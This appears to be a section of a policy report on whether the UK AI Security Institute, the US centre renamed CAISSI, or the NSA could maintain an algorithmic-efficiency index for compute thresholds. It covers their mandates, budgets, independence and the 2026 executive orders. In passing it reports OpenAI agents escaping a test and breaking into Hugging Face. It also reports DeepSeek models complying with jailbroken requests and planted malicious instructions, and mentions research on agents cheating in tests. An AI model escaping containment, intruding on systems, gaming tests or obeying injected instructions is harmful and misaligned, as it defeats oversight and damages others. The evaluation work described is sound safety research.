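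By July 2025 ministers had stopped repeating the promise, although neither minister cited here withdrew it. When an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, junior minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them. Her answer doesn't mention the institute (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In October a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI's advisory role would grow to include binding regulatory functions. The minister, Lloyd, praised AISI's research, repeated the point about existing regulators and added that the government wanted the UK to be prepared for the changes AI would bring (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

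Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney received a similar reply when she asked for the date of the consultation. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), she argued that AISI needed a statutory footing and regulatory powers, and pointed out that Kyle himself had once favoured legislation to make companies release their safety data. The government did work on the question, though no bill has followed. RAND's staff profile *Antony Declercq* describes how a former AISI official led its work on designing institutions for AI security regulation.

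Pressure for legislation increased after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that the UK still has no comprehensive AI law and saw no movement towards one under Burnham.

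A private member's bill from Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban superintelligent AI and let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors". These could conceivably include large amounts of compute, so the bill is the closest the UK has to a route towards a compute threshold. It is unlikely to lead to one, because private members' bills rarely pass. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) also reports that the government has said it won't support the bill.

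Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". His plans would help identify and report serious AI incidents by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services such as energy and water. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI policy research body, replied in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

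Nothing Burnham announced on 30 November gives AISI a statutory footing or a power to obtain data. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked AI companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, and promised to pass the cyber bill and set up a cabinet committee on AI.

AISI has influence but no powers. Transformer judges that it is more influential within its own government than the US centre is in Washington, and a minister told a UK parliamentary committee that it often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. This influence could help an efficiency figure reach decision-makers. But Britain has no compute threshold, so any legal use of the figure would have to come from abroad. The European Commission could cite the figure as evidence when it revises its own threshold, but could hardly let the threshold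 change automatically with the figure.

### Ministers, developers and Parliament

Ministers can direct AISI's work, and Kyle's use of "instructed" shows that they do. No statute sets out how its director is appointed or removed, and the public record doesn't seem to explain how de Zoete was chosen. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that she continues to advise the government's AI Taskforce in her new role. Her holding both posts helps to explain AISI's influence in government. It would be unacceptable for the custodian of a legal figure, because the person responsible for the method would also be advising the politician who had to deal with the consequences.

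Publication is also partly a political decision. On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". This frankness is some evidence that AISI's leaders will tell a prime minister uncomfortable things. But Burnham was about to call for international action on AI and the letter supported his case, so its publication is weak evidence of how a government would treat a finding it disliked.

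In January 2026 Narayan declined to tell Parliament which companies had given AISI access to their latest models, citing commercial and security sensitivities, and added that AISI aims to publish results "where possible" (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). That policy is reasonable for security tests, but the custodian of an index would need to publish on a fixed date and make public the list of models behind the figure. British statistics law sets strict rules for releasing figures such as inflation, but AISI publishes its trends as research.

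The institute's ties to developers create a different kind of pressure. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, several of its leaders used to work for the companies it tests, and it depends on those companies for early access to their models. On the day Kyle announced the new name, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to support economic growth. There is no evidence that these ties have softened AISI's findings, and its researchers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. An efficiency figure would still test the relationship in a new way, because companies often welcome a report that helps them fix a weakness but gain nothing from a figure that puts more of their models under supervision.

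Parliament could in principle counterbalance ministers and companies, but one of its committees has struggled to arrange a meeting with AISI. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to see AISI for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. In a letter to de Zoete of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had not confirmed the request for almost two months and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. He wrote, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", and asked for a reply by 15 September.

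The delay may well have been a scheduling problem. The government was reorganising AISI's parent ministry at the time, and de Zoete did answer another committee's questions about access to models that month. But a committee chair had to write to the director and copy in the minister to get a suitable date, and an annual duty to report to Parliament would have made that unnecessary.

### The case for informality

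De Zoete credits AISI's "trusted relationships" with getting it access to the most important new models, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports. The argument is that developers cooperate because AISI can't punish them. If its testers find a way past a model's safeguards, they tell the company, which fixes the problem and often asks them to check again. With a regulator, the company would worry that any finding could become evidence against it, and its lawyers would want to see each answer first. Informality also makes AISI quick. It could report on Mythos within a week, whereas the AI Office, which has legal powers, struggled for months to get access.

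The events of September 2026 partly support the case against relying on goodwill. Anthropic withheld a model, and the White House asked Anthropic's main American competitor to do the same. AISI had no legal argument to make, so ministers had to negotiate. But British legislation might not have helped. Earlier in the year the US government had temporarily stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The UK can set conditions for companies that sell models in Britain, but no British statute can override a US restriction like that.

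A better reply is that an index needs a different kind of cooperation than safety testing does. Testers can learn a lot from one willing company, and if another refuses, they lose only what they would have learned about that company's model. An index needs comparable compute data from many developers every year, including those that expect to lose from the result. If the companies with the biggest efficiency gains can decline to answer, the index will understate progress in the years when a fixed threshold is most out of date.

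A narrow law could probably get the compute data without doing much damage to developers' trust in AISI. Developers above a modest size would have to report a few figures on each model, such as training compute, parameters and tokens, while safety testing would remain voluntary. Companies already have to keep similar records for the EU, so the extra work would be small. They might still be more guarded with AISI if it also compiled the efficiency figure, and the government would have to decide whether to take that risk when the UK has no compute threshold to adjust.

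## The US centre from AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US centre has skilled testers and, like AISI, can examine models before release. But it has far less money than AISI and no statutory basis. In 2026 the White House removed one of its directors within days and reportedly told it to stop publishing its results.

### Three names

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's purpose as understanding the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on how to reduce them.

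On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised the new centre would enhance American innovation.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission continued under a new name. MacKenzie seems to have been right about the daily work, since two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in mid-2026 that it was still testing models as it had under Biden. Carvao has the better case on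 what the government wants from that work, because many of the duties Lutnick announced concern foreign rivals.

The centre's third name came from a presidential order. On 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. NIST's topic page for the field, *Super intelligence* (2017), shows an edit dated the next day, and by 12 October news agencies were calling the centre CAISSI. The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one, so the centre's field didn't change. The full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* limits the change to "non-statutory documents", so a name that Congress had written into law would have been harder to replace.

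NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, an advisory group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the renamed NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium has six task groups. One covers evaluation science and measurement, and another covers documentation cards, standard summaries of a model or dataset. Those two groups could help with an index by agreeing on what counts as the same capability and on a common form for reporting training compute. However, NIST has published no record of the consortium's meetings or achievements since its launch in 2024, so outsiders couldn't tell which companies had shaped the method.

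### What the mission covers

The duties Lutnick announced in June 2025 are still the centre's duties, almost word for word. NIST lists the same six for CAISSI, with "SI" in place of "AI":

| Duty | Other changes since June 2025 | Use for an efficiency index |
|---|---|---|
| Develop guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help industry write voluntary standards | "NIST staff" replaces NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organisations | Covers measurement, but only of security |
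| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | None | Gives access to models |
| Assess American and adversary capabilities, foreign adoption and the state of international competition | None | The closest fit |
| Assess security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | None | None |
| Coordinate evaluation methods with other federal agencies | None | Could help with testing |
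| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and ensure US dominance of international standards | "NIST staff" replaces the Information Technology Laboratory | Conflicts with a custodian's neutrality |

Neither version mentions training compute, algorithmic efficiency or thresholds. The centre could probably fit an efficiency study under the third duty, because the amount of compute Chinese developers need to match an American model is strong evidence of the state of competition. But it would only be permitted to do the study, with no duty to repeat it each year or publish the result.

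The sixth duty is a bigger problem than the missing mandate. A high efficiency figure strengthens the case for lowering the EU's threshold, which would put more American models under European supervision. The centre's staff would be supplying evidence for the kind of rule they are supposed to guard against. A defender could reply that the duty covers only "unnecessary" regulation, and that different staff could measure efficiency and represent the United States abroad. That separation would be hard to maintain in such a small organisation, and European officials would have good reason to doubt any low figure the centre produced.

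### Money and people

Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's funding at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government. The loan covered the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, so it stopped adding to the centre's funding at the end of September 2026.

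Published comparisons with Britain differ mainly because they use either $10 million or $15 million for the US centre. Transformer says AISI has almost six times the funding, which is consistent with a British budget of $88 million and an American one of $15 million. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. It would be closer to one-ninth of $88 million, so the Associated Press may have used a different exchange rate or an older budget. Neither comparison includes the extra £120 million in Britain's October Budget. If the British government spreads that over three years, AISI will have about fourteen times the US centre's $10 million.

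The Institute for Progress compares each budget with total government spending, which makes the gap look much larger. By that measure, the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain. The comparison fairly measures how much priority each government gives the work, but it is a poor guide to what the work costs, since testing a model doesn't cost more in a bigger country.

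The centre's headcount also has to be estimated from comparisons. Transformer says AISI has more than three times as many staff. One report in May 2026 put AISI at roughly 100 employees, which would give the US centre no more than about 33. The US centre could have somewhat more if Transformer used AISI's own, higher figure. The Associated Press mentions departures since then.

A custodian team would use much of the centre's budget. The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, a salary of $195,200 plus overheads. At that rate, the fifteen specialists guessed at earlier would cost $5.25 million a year, more than half of the regular appropriation. The smaller set of training experiments, at $1.6 million, would take another 16%. The larger set, at $15 million, would exceed the entire appropriation.

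Even a well-funded centre might not be able to pay for the larger set. The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The institute budgets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, which comes to less than $6 million. That is reasonable for testing finished models, as the estimate intended, but an index would need extra money to train new ones.

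The centre's technical reputation is better than its budget suggests. In July 2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend. Transformer reports that many people consider the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Such staff are hard to keep. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wants an organisation able to recruit them for "tours of duty". Short stints suit a testing team that needs fresh knowledge of how companies build models, but they create the same continuity problem for an index as the AI Office's temporary contracts.

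By early May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards so that testers can see what a model is able to do, including things its usual safeguards would block.

Transformer takes a less favourable view of the results. It notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI may be better at finding them, but the difference could also reflect the terms on which the US centre works. Its agreements with leading developers provide for confidential sharing of results, according to a slide presentation by NIST (2026).

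According to the same slides, the centre's agreements give it access to models before and after release, private benchmarks, and data on how AI is spreading. Training compute isn't mentioned, and the centre's data would fall short there. The centre is better prepared for the capability half of an index, since it has guidelines on statistical models for evaluations and published research on how AI agents cheat in tests.

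### What the evaluations of Chinese models show

The centre's best-known published work is its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public. The centre had built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private, which keeps developers from training models on the questions.

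NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. The models differed more on security. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. As an agent, it was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert it from the user's task.

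The cost comparison comes closest to an efficiency index because it holds capability roughly fixed. Across 13 performance benchmarks, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But the centre compared the cost of using the models rather than training them, and the cost of use depends on the seller's profit margin and how much text a model writes per answer.

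The evaluation is encouraging as a test of skill but more worrying as a test of independence. The White House chose the subject in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, where it told the centre to study Chinese models for, among other things, "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models did. NIST's announcement reports no similar test for claims the US government favours.

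Lutnick drew his own conclusion, that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This fits the security results well but the performance results less well, and it leaves out how much compute each company needed for training, where DeepSeek has its strongest claim. There is no sign that Lutnick or anyone else altered the measurements. But a company that comes under new duties because of an official figure shouldn't first learn of that figure from a politician claiming victory.

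The centre's later work is more restrained. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) says the Chinese model was "probably" the most capable open model when it was released in June. It puts the model's overall capabilities level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. AISI estimated that this model and one other lagged by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which is consistent with CAISI's result. The two governments share research under a memorandum, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they had no connection.

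A summary from NIST (2026) plots the best American and Chinese models over time on a single capability scale, with 95% confidence intervals. On this scale, a rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = 10^{\Delta/400} \times \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the weaker and stronger models' chances of solving a task, and Δ is the difference between their scores. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, a model that scores 400 points higher has about a 91% chance, and one that scores 100 points higher has about a 64% chance.

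This does nearly the same job as the capability score in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. The centre therefore already has a common scale for models that didn't all exist at the same time, which is one of the harder parts of an index to build. As with AISI's lag figures, the centre lacks reliable training compute data for each model.

Chinese models would also test the custodian's neutrality. Including efficient ones, such as DeepSeek's, tends to raise the measured efficiency gain. A body whose mission is American dominance could be tempted to dismiss these results as the product of distillation from American models. That explanation would sometimes be correct, so the bias would be hard to spot.

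### What happened in 2026

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article from June carried by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Several outlets reported the removal, but the explanation for it comes from officials the article doesn't name.

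Chris Fall had taken over by 5 May, when NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website without explanation. Unnamed people told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on testing AI models. The agreements may have remained in force, since removing the announcement would not in itself have ended them.

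Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. About a week later the Journal, again citing unnamed people, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. In the remarks the Journal printed, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but did not address the halt.

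Republican senator Ted Budd, from the president's own party, objected to the halt in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The halt wasn't complete, because NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. That assessment was still the news item on the centre's page in late November, and the Associated Press reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's public reports had stopped. One exception doesn't prove a policy, but it concerned a Chinese model, and the centre's other well-known publications are also about Chinese models. An index also needs results for American models, published whether or not they are favourable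 to the companies involved.

Meanwhile the centre had little say in the government's biggest decisions about AI. Transformer reported in July that the centre was only peripherally involved when the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall received a briefing on what the Anthropic models could do, and his office apparently tested one of them days before it went offline. But senior White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders seem to have decided the matter among themselves.

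Fall resigned after a few months. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was acting director.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) passed on a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. It also said that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. Both claims came from unnamed officials, one at the White House and one at the Commerce Department.

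Four weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They, too, spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions. The two accounts differ on whether staff were moving or only reporting, but they come from different sources and both suggest a transfer of control, so some transfer has probably taken place.

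For a custodian, an informal arrangement is worse than an official transfer, which would leave a document that Congress or a court could examine. With informal reporting, an adviser can ask the custodian to hold a figure back for a month without anyone outside knowing.

### Security, influence and control

The administration has a reasonable argument for keeping some results secret. A detailed assessment of how well a model breaks into computer networks could help criminals choose a tool, or show a foreign government what American testers know. The concern became more pressing after Mythos. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in model testing. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share classified test results with developers and researchers.

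That argument hardly applies to a yearly efficiency figure, which would not help an attacker choose a model or get past its safeguards. But the reported halt covered model assessments in general, not just the sensitive parts of cyber tests. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is framing model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. If a custodian answered to the same officials, they could withhold its figure on those grounds, even if it was harmless.

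The White House also gives poor coordination as a reason for taking control of the centre. An official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Some outsiders also think the move could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

This argument has some merit. The centre's distance from the White House didn't give it much influence over the decisions on Mythos and Fable, and AISI had more influence in London partly because its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister. Kratsios, who would be one of the centre's new bosses, told Congress in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for the centre, nearly triple its regular appropriation, with some of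 the money for assessing AI progress in the United States and abroad.

The centre would also report to Cairncross, whom the Journal's sources name as one of the officials behind the publication halt. A research unit might sensibly accept reporting to both men, since advice that reaches the right people can be more useful than a public report. The custodian of an index can't accept that arrangement, because its figure is useful only if companies and foreign regulators believe that nobody in the White House could have held it back.

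The White House's AI Action Plan also calls on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. An elected government is entitled to set priorities for such a guide, but the request shows that officials are willing to edit a technical publication for political reasons. NIST has no rule that would protect an efficiency figure from the same kind of editing.

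Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. None of the reports on the events of 2026 alleges that anyone changed a result, but the evidence that officials muted findings is much stronger.

### The bills in Congress

The proposal further along in Congress is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, a bipartisan bill sponsored by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte. It would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously at the end of June 2026, but the Associated Press's November account of the centre mentions no such law. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

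Obernolte told Kratsios in July that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he had offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer gives a different reason, though both may be true. It says a procedural rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million.

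The bill would increase the centre's capacity only slightly. Even with $20 million a year, a custodian team of fifteen would use about a quarter of the budget, before the cost of any experiments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could do something similar to its present work, "maybe a little bit better".

The bill would give the centre the statutory mandate that AISI lacks, but it would mostly write the centre's present work into law, and that work depends on voluntary agreements. As reported, the bill adds no power to demand compute data and no duty to publish an efficiency figure. A statute would offer some political protection by making the centre harder to abolish or rename, but the White House could still remove a director after four days unless the law also limited the reasons for dismissal.

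The Great American AI Act, drafted by Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, would go further and authorise $100 million for the centre, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. That would be enough to pay for the custodian team and, with some sacrifices elsewhere, the larger set of experiments. The draft would also move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and let it license private organisations that audit AI models. The leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

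Licensed auditors could solve part of the data problem. If the centre made checking training compute a condition of the licence, auditors could verify each developer's figures on site and pass them on in a standard form. The draft wasn't written for this, and it would cover only the leading developers, so an index would still lack data on smaller companies' models. The draft would also do little to insulate the centre from politics, because the centre would still answer to the Commerce Secretary.

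The bill was also unlikely to pass. By July 2026 its sponsors hadn't introduced it and were instead trying to pass parts of it separately. It had lost the support of most Democrats because one section would override state AI laws.

A third bill, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation to let companies and charities support NIST's work, including the centre's. The foundation could pay for fellowships and research partnerships that Congress won't fund. But it would be a bad way to fund an index, because its donors could include companies whose legal duties depend on the result. OpenAI has already asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, though that may only show that it respects the testers.

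The AI Security and Innovation Act also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, to another part of the Commerce Department or a separate agency within it. Some lawmakers have considered other departments, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety testing. The Department of Energy would be the most useful choice for an index, since it has supercomputers and experience with national security research. But the president can fire the energy secretary too, so the move would improve the centre's capacity without better protecting its figures from White House interference.

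## Who keeps the thresholds in US executive orders and state laws

The US centre has no legal compute threshold to maintain because the federal government no longer has one. A federal threshold existed for fifteen months under an executive order that made the Commerce Department responsible for updating it. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) has been responsible for deciding which models are powerful enough for a federal review. Compute thresholds remain in state laws, and in California only the legislature can change the figure.

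### The federal threshold of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, to require reports from any developer training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The developer had to tell the government about the training run, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

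Both figures were interim. The Commerce Secretary had to define the technical conditions for reporting and then update them regularly, after consulting the departments in charge of foreign policy, defence, energy and intelligence. This is the closest the federal government has come to appointing a custodian. The Secretary could have lowered the threshold every year without asking Congress, but the order didn't require the Secretary to publish an efficiency figure, and it didn't name a method or set dates for the updates.

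In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, proposed a rule that kept the 10^26 figure and would have required developers to report every quarter. The bureau was a more natural choice than the AI Safety Institute, in the same department, because it was used to enforcing rules, while the institute worked through voluntary agreements.

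President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before the bureau had adopted the rule. This ended Commerce's duty to update the threshold, which it had never changed. While the order was in force, the compute needed for a given capability fell by almost a factor of four if efficiency improves 3× a year, or by a factor of nine if it improves 6× a year. To keep tracking the same level of capability, the threshold would have had to fall to about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the first case and 1.1 × 10^25 in the second.

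### The capability threshold of 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump issued on 2 June 2026, doesn't mention training compute. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The three bodies also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

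The three must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. An earlier draft didn't mention NIST's director, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The NSA director makes the final determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. NIST can therefore comment on how the government builds its tests, but it has no guaranteed say in the result because Commerce isn't among those consulted at that stage.

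The order doesn't make entirely clear whether the NSA director determines the threshold, the designation of each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, which seems the most natural interpretation because the order names nobody else to designate models.

Designation has fairly mild formal consequences. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days (the earlier draft asked for 90) before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and help choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and section 3 expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes in the think tank's *Promoting Advanced Artificial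 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the framework covers only models a company plans to release, not those it uses only internally.

A capability threshold avoids the problem that an efficiency index is meant to solve. In the relation from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, a model's capability depends on its training compute *F*, the quality of its algorithms *b* and a constant *k*. The compute that corresponds to a fixed capability level *C*\* is then:

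$$F^* = e^{(C^* - b)/k}$$

As algorithms improve, *b* rises and *F*\* falls by the yearly efficiency gain, just as an indexed compute threshold would. But nobody has to estimate *k* or the gain, because testers can find out directly whether a small model can break into networks as well as a large one. The relation describes general capability, so it fits cyber skills only roughly, but the reasoning is the same.

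The drawback is that testers can measure a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. They also need access to it, and the order lets the developer decide whether to grant that. Under a compute threshold backed by a reporting duty, the government would learn of a model even if its developer preferred not to submit it.

The capability level can also change. Sanders points out any threshold either rises over time to cover only the most advanced models, or stays fixed and covers a growing share of all models. The European Commission faces the same choice. If the NSA raised *C*\* each year by as much as *b* rose, *F*\* would stay the same, and better algorithms would bring no additional models under review. Because the process is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA is doing this.

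### What the government has put into effect

The White House says it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House will not disclose the contents, who has seen them, or when companies will start using the framework. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the document was still unpublished on 10 September. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists noted that the order does not publicly define a covered frontier model. A finished framework therefore probably exists, but there is no public evidence of how well it works.

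Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the vetting would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt lower-cost AI software. If that is right, the framework exempts many of the cheaper models that a fixed compute threshold misses, and covering those models is the main advantage of a capability threshold.

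The agencies may also lack the resources for the work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what resources the benchmarking will need. Michelle Nie of CNAS writes that CISA has lost about a third of its staff since 2025 and the president's 2027 budget would cut its funding by another $707 million. The NSA will probably have to do much of the measuring itself.

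Over the summer, the government controlled access to new models mostly by other means. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) reports that the export controls took Anthropic's models offline for nineteen days and that the restricted release of GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks. Roughly 100 organisations had access to the restricted models, under criteria the government hasn't published. She also argues that an executive order can't force companies to hand over their models unless it uses powers Congress has already granted, such as those in the Defense Production Act. She is right about the law, but a company that has just seen a competitor's product taken offline may still feel pressure to comply.

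The next change could come from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* lists the other members Trump named, none of whom comes from the Commerce Department: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and a defence undersecretary.

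The group has 120 days to send recommendations to the president, according to MeriTalk (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from the first official meeting on 15 October, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. At that meeting, the group commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". A White House account of the meeting mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

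Two days later, Clayton said the group was considering compulsory incident reporting. That would be a change from the voluntary approach, but it wouldn't produce an efficiency figure. A threshold could still come up under "accountability", since somebody has to decide which developers must report. The group has not mentioned compute in its public statements so far.

### An intelligence agency or a civilian publisher

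The first argument for the NSA is its knowledge of cyber operations. It can test models against software weaknesses and attack methods that it can't share with a civilian body. In his letter asking the White House to let the US centre keep publishing, Senator Ted Budd also praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise". He wanted the two bodies to work together.

The NSA is also used to guarding secrets, which matters for both test questions and detailed cyber results. Semafor's columnist adds that the framework mainly gives the government a head start on capabilities that matter for attack and defence, and that it would want to keep these private anyway. He thinks nobody expects the tests to certify a model as safe. His argument is a good defence of secrecy for intelligence work, but it suggests the tests are a poor basis for legal duties.

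Test questions can stay secret while other information becomes public. Sanders notes that evaluators routinely publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks, and calls the classified process unusual. De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent. For decades the US government has published the thresholds that trigger those controls, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of a processor, while keeping its assessment methods classified, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them.

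She wants the same for AI. The government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, so that a developer can predict the outcome before a training run ends. It could also keep a public screen, based on compute or capability, and update it as technology changes. An efficiency figure would be useful for those updates. If the government lowered a compute screen in line with the figure, developers would know when to expect a review, and officials would then use the classified tests to decide whether the model is covered. An error in the figure would put a company through one unnecessary review, which is much less of a burden than the full set of duties under the EU's Act.

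The Federation of American Scientists worries more about errors. The NSA sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside experts can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that the Defense Department choose federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to carry out independent assessments. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

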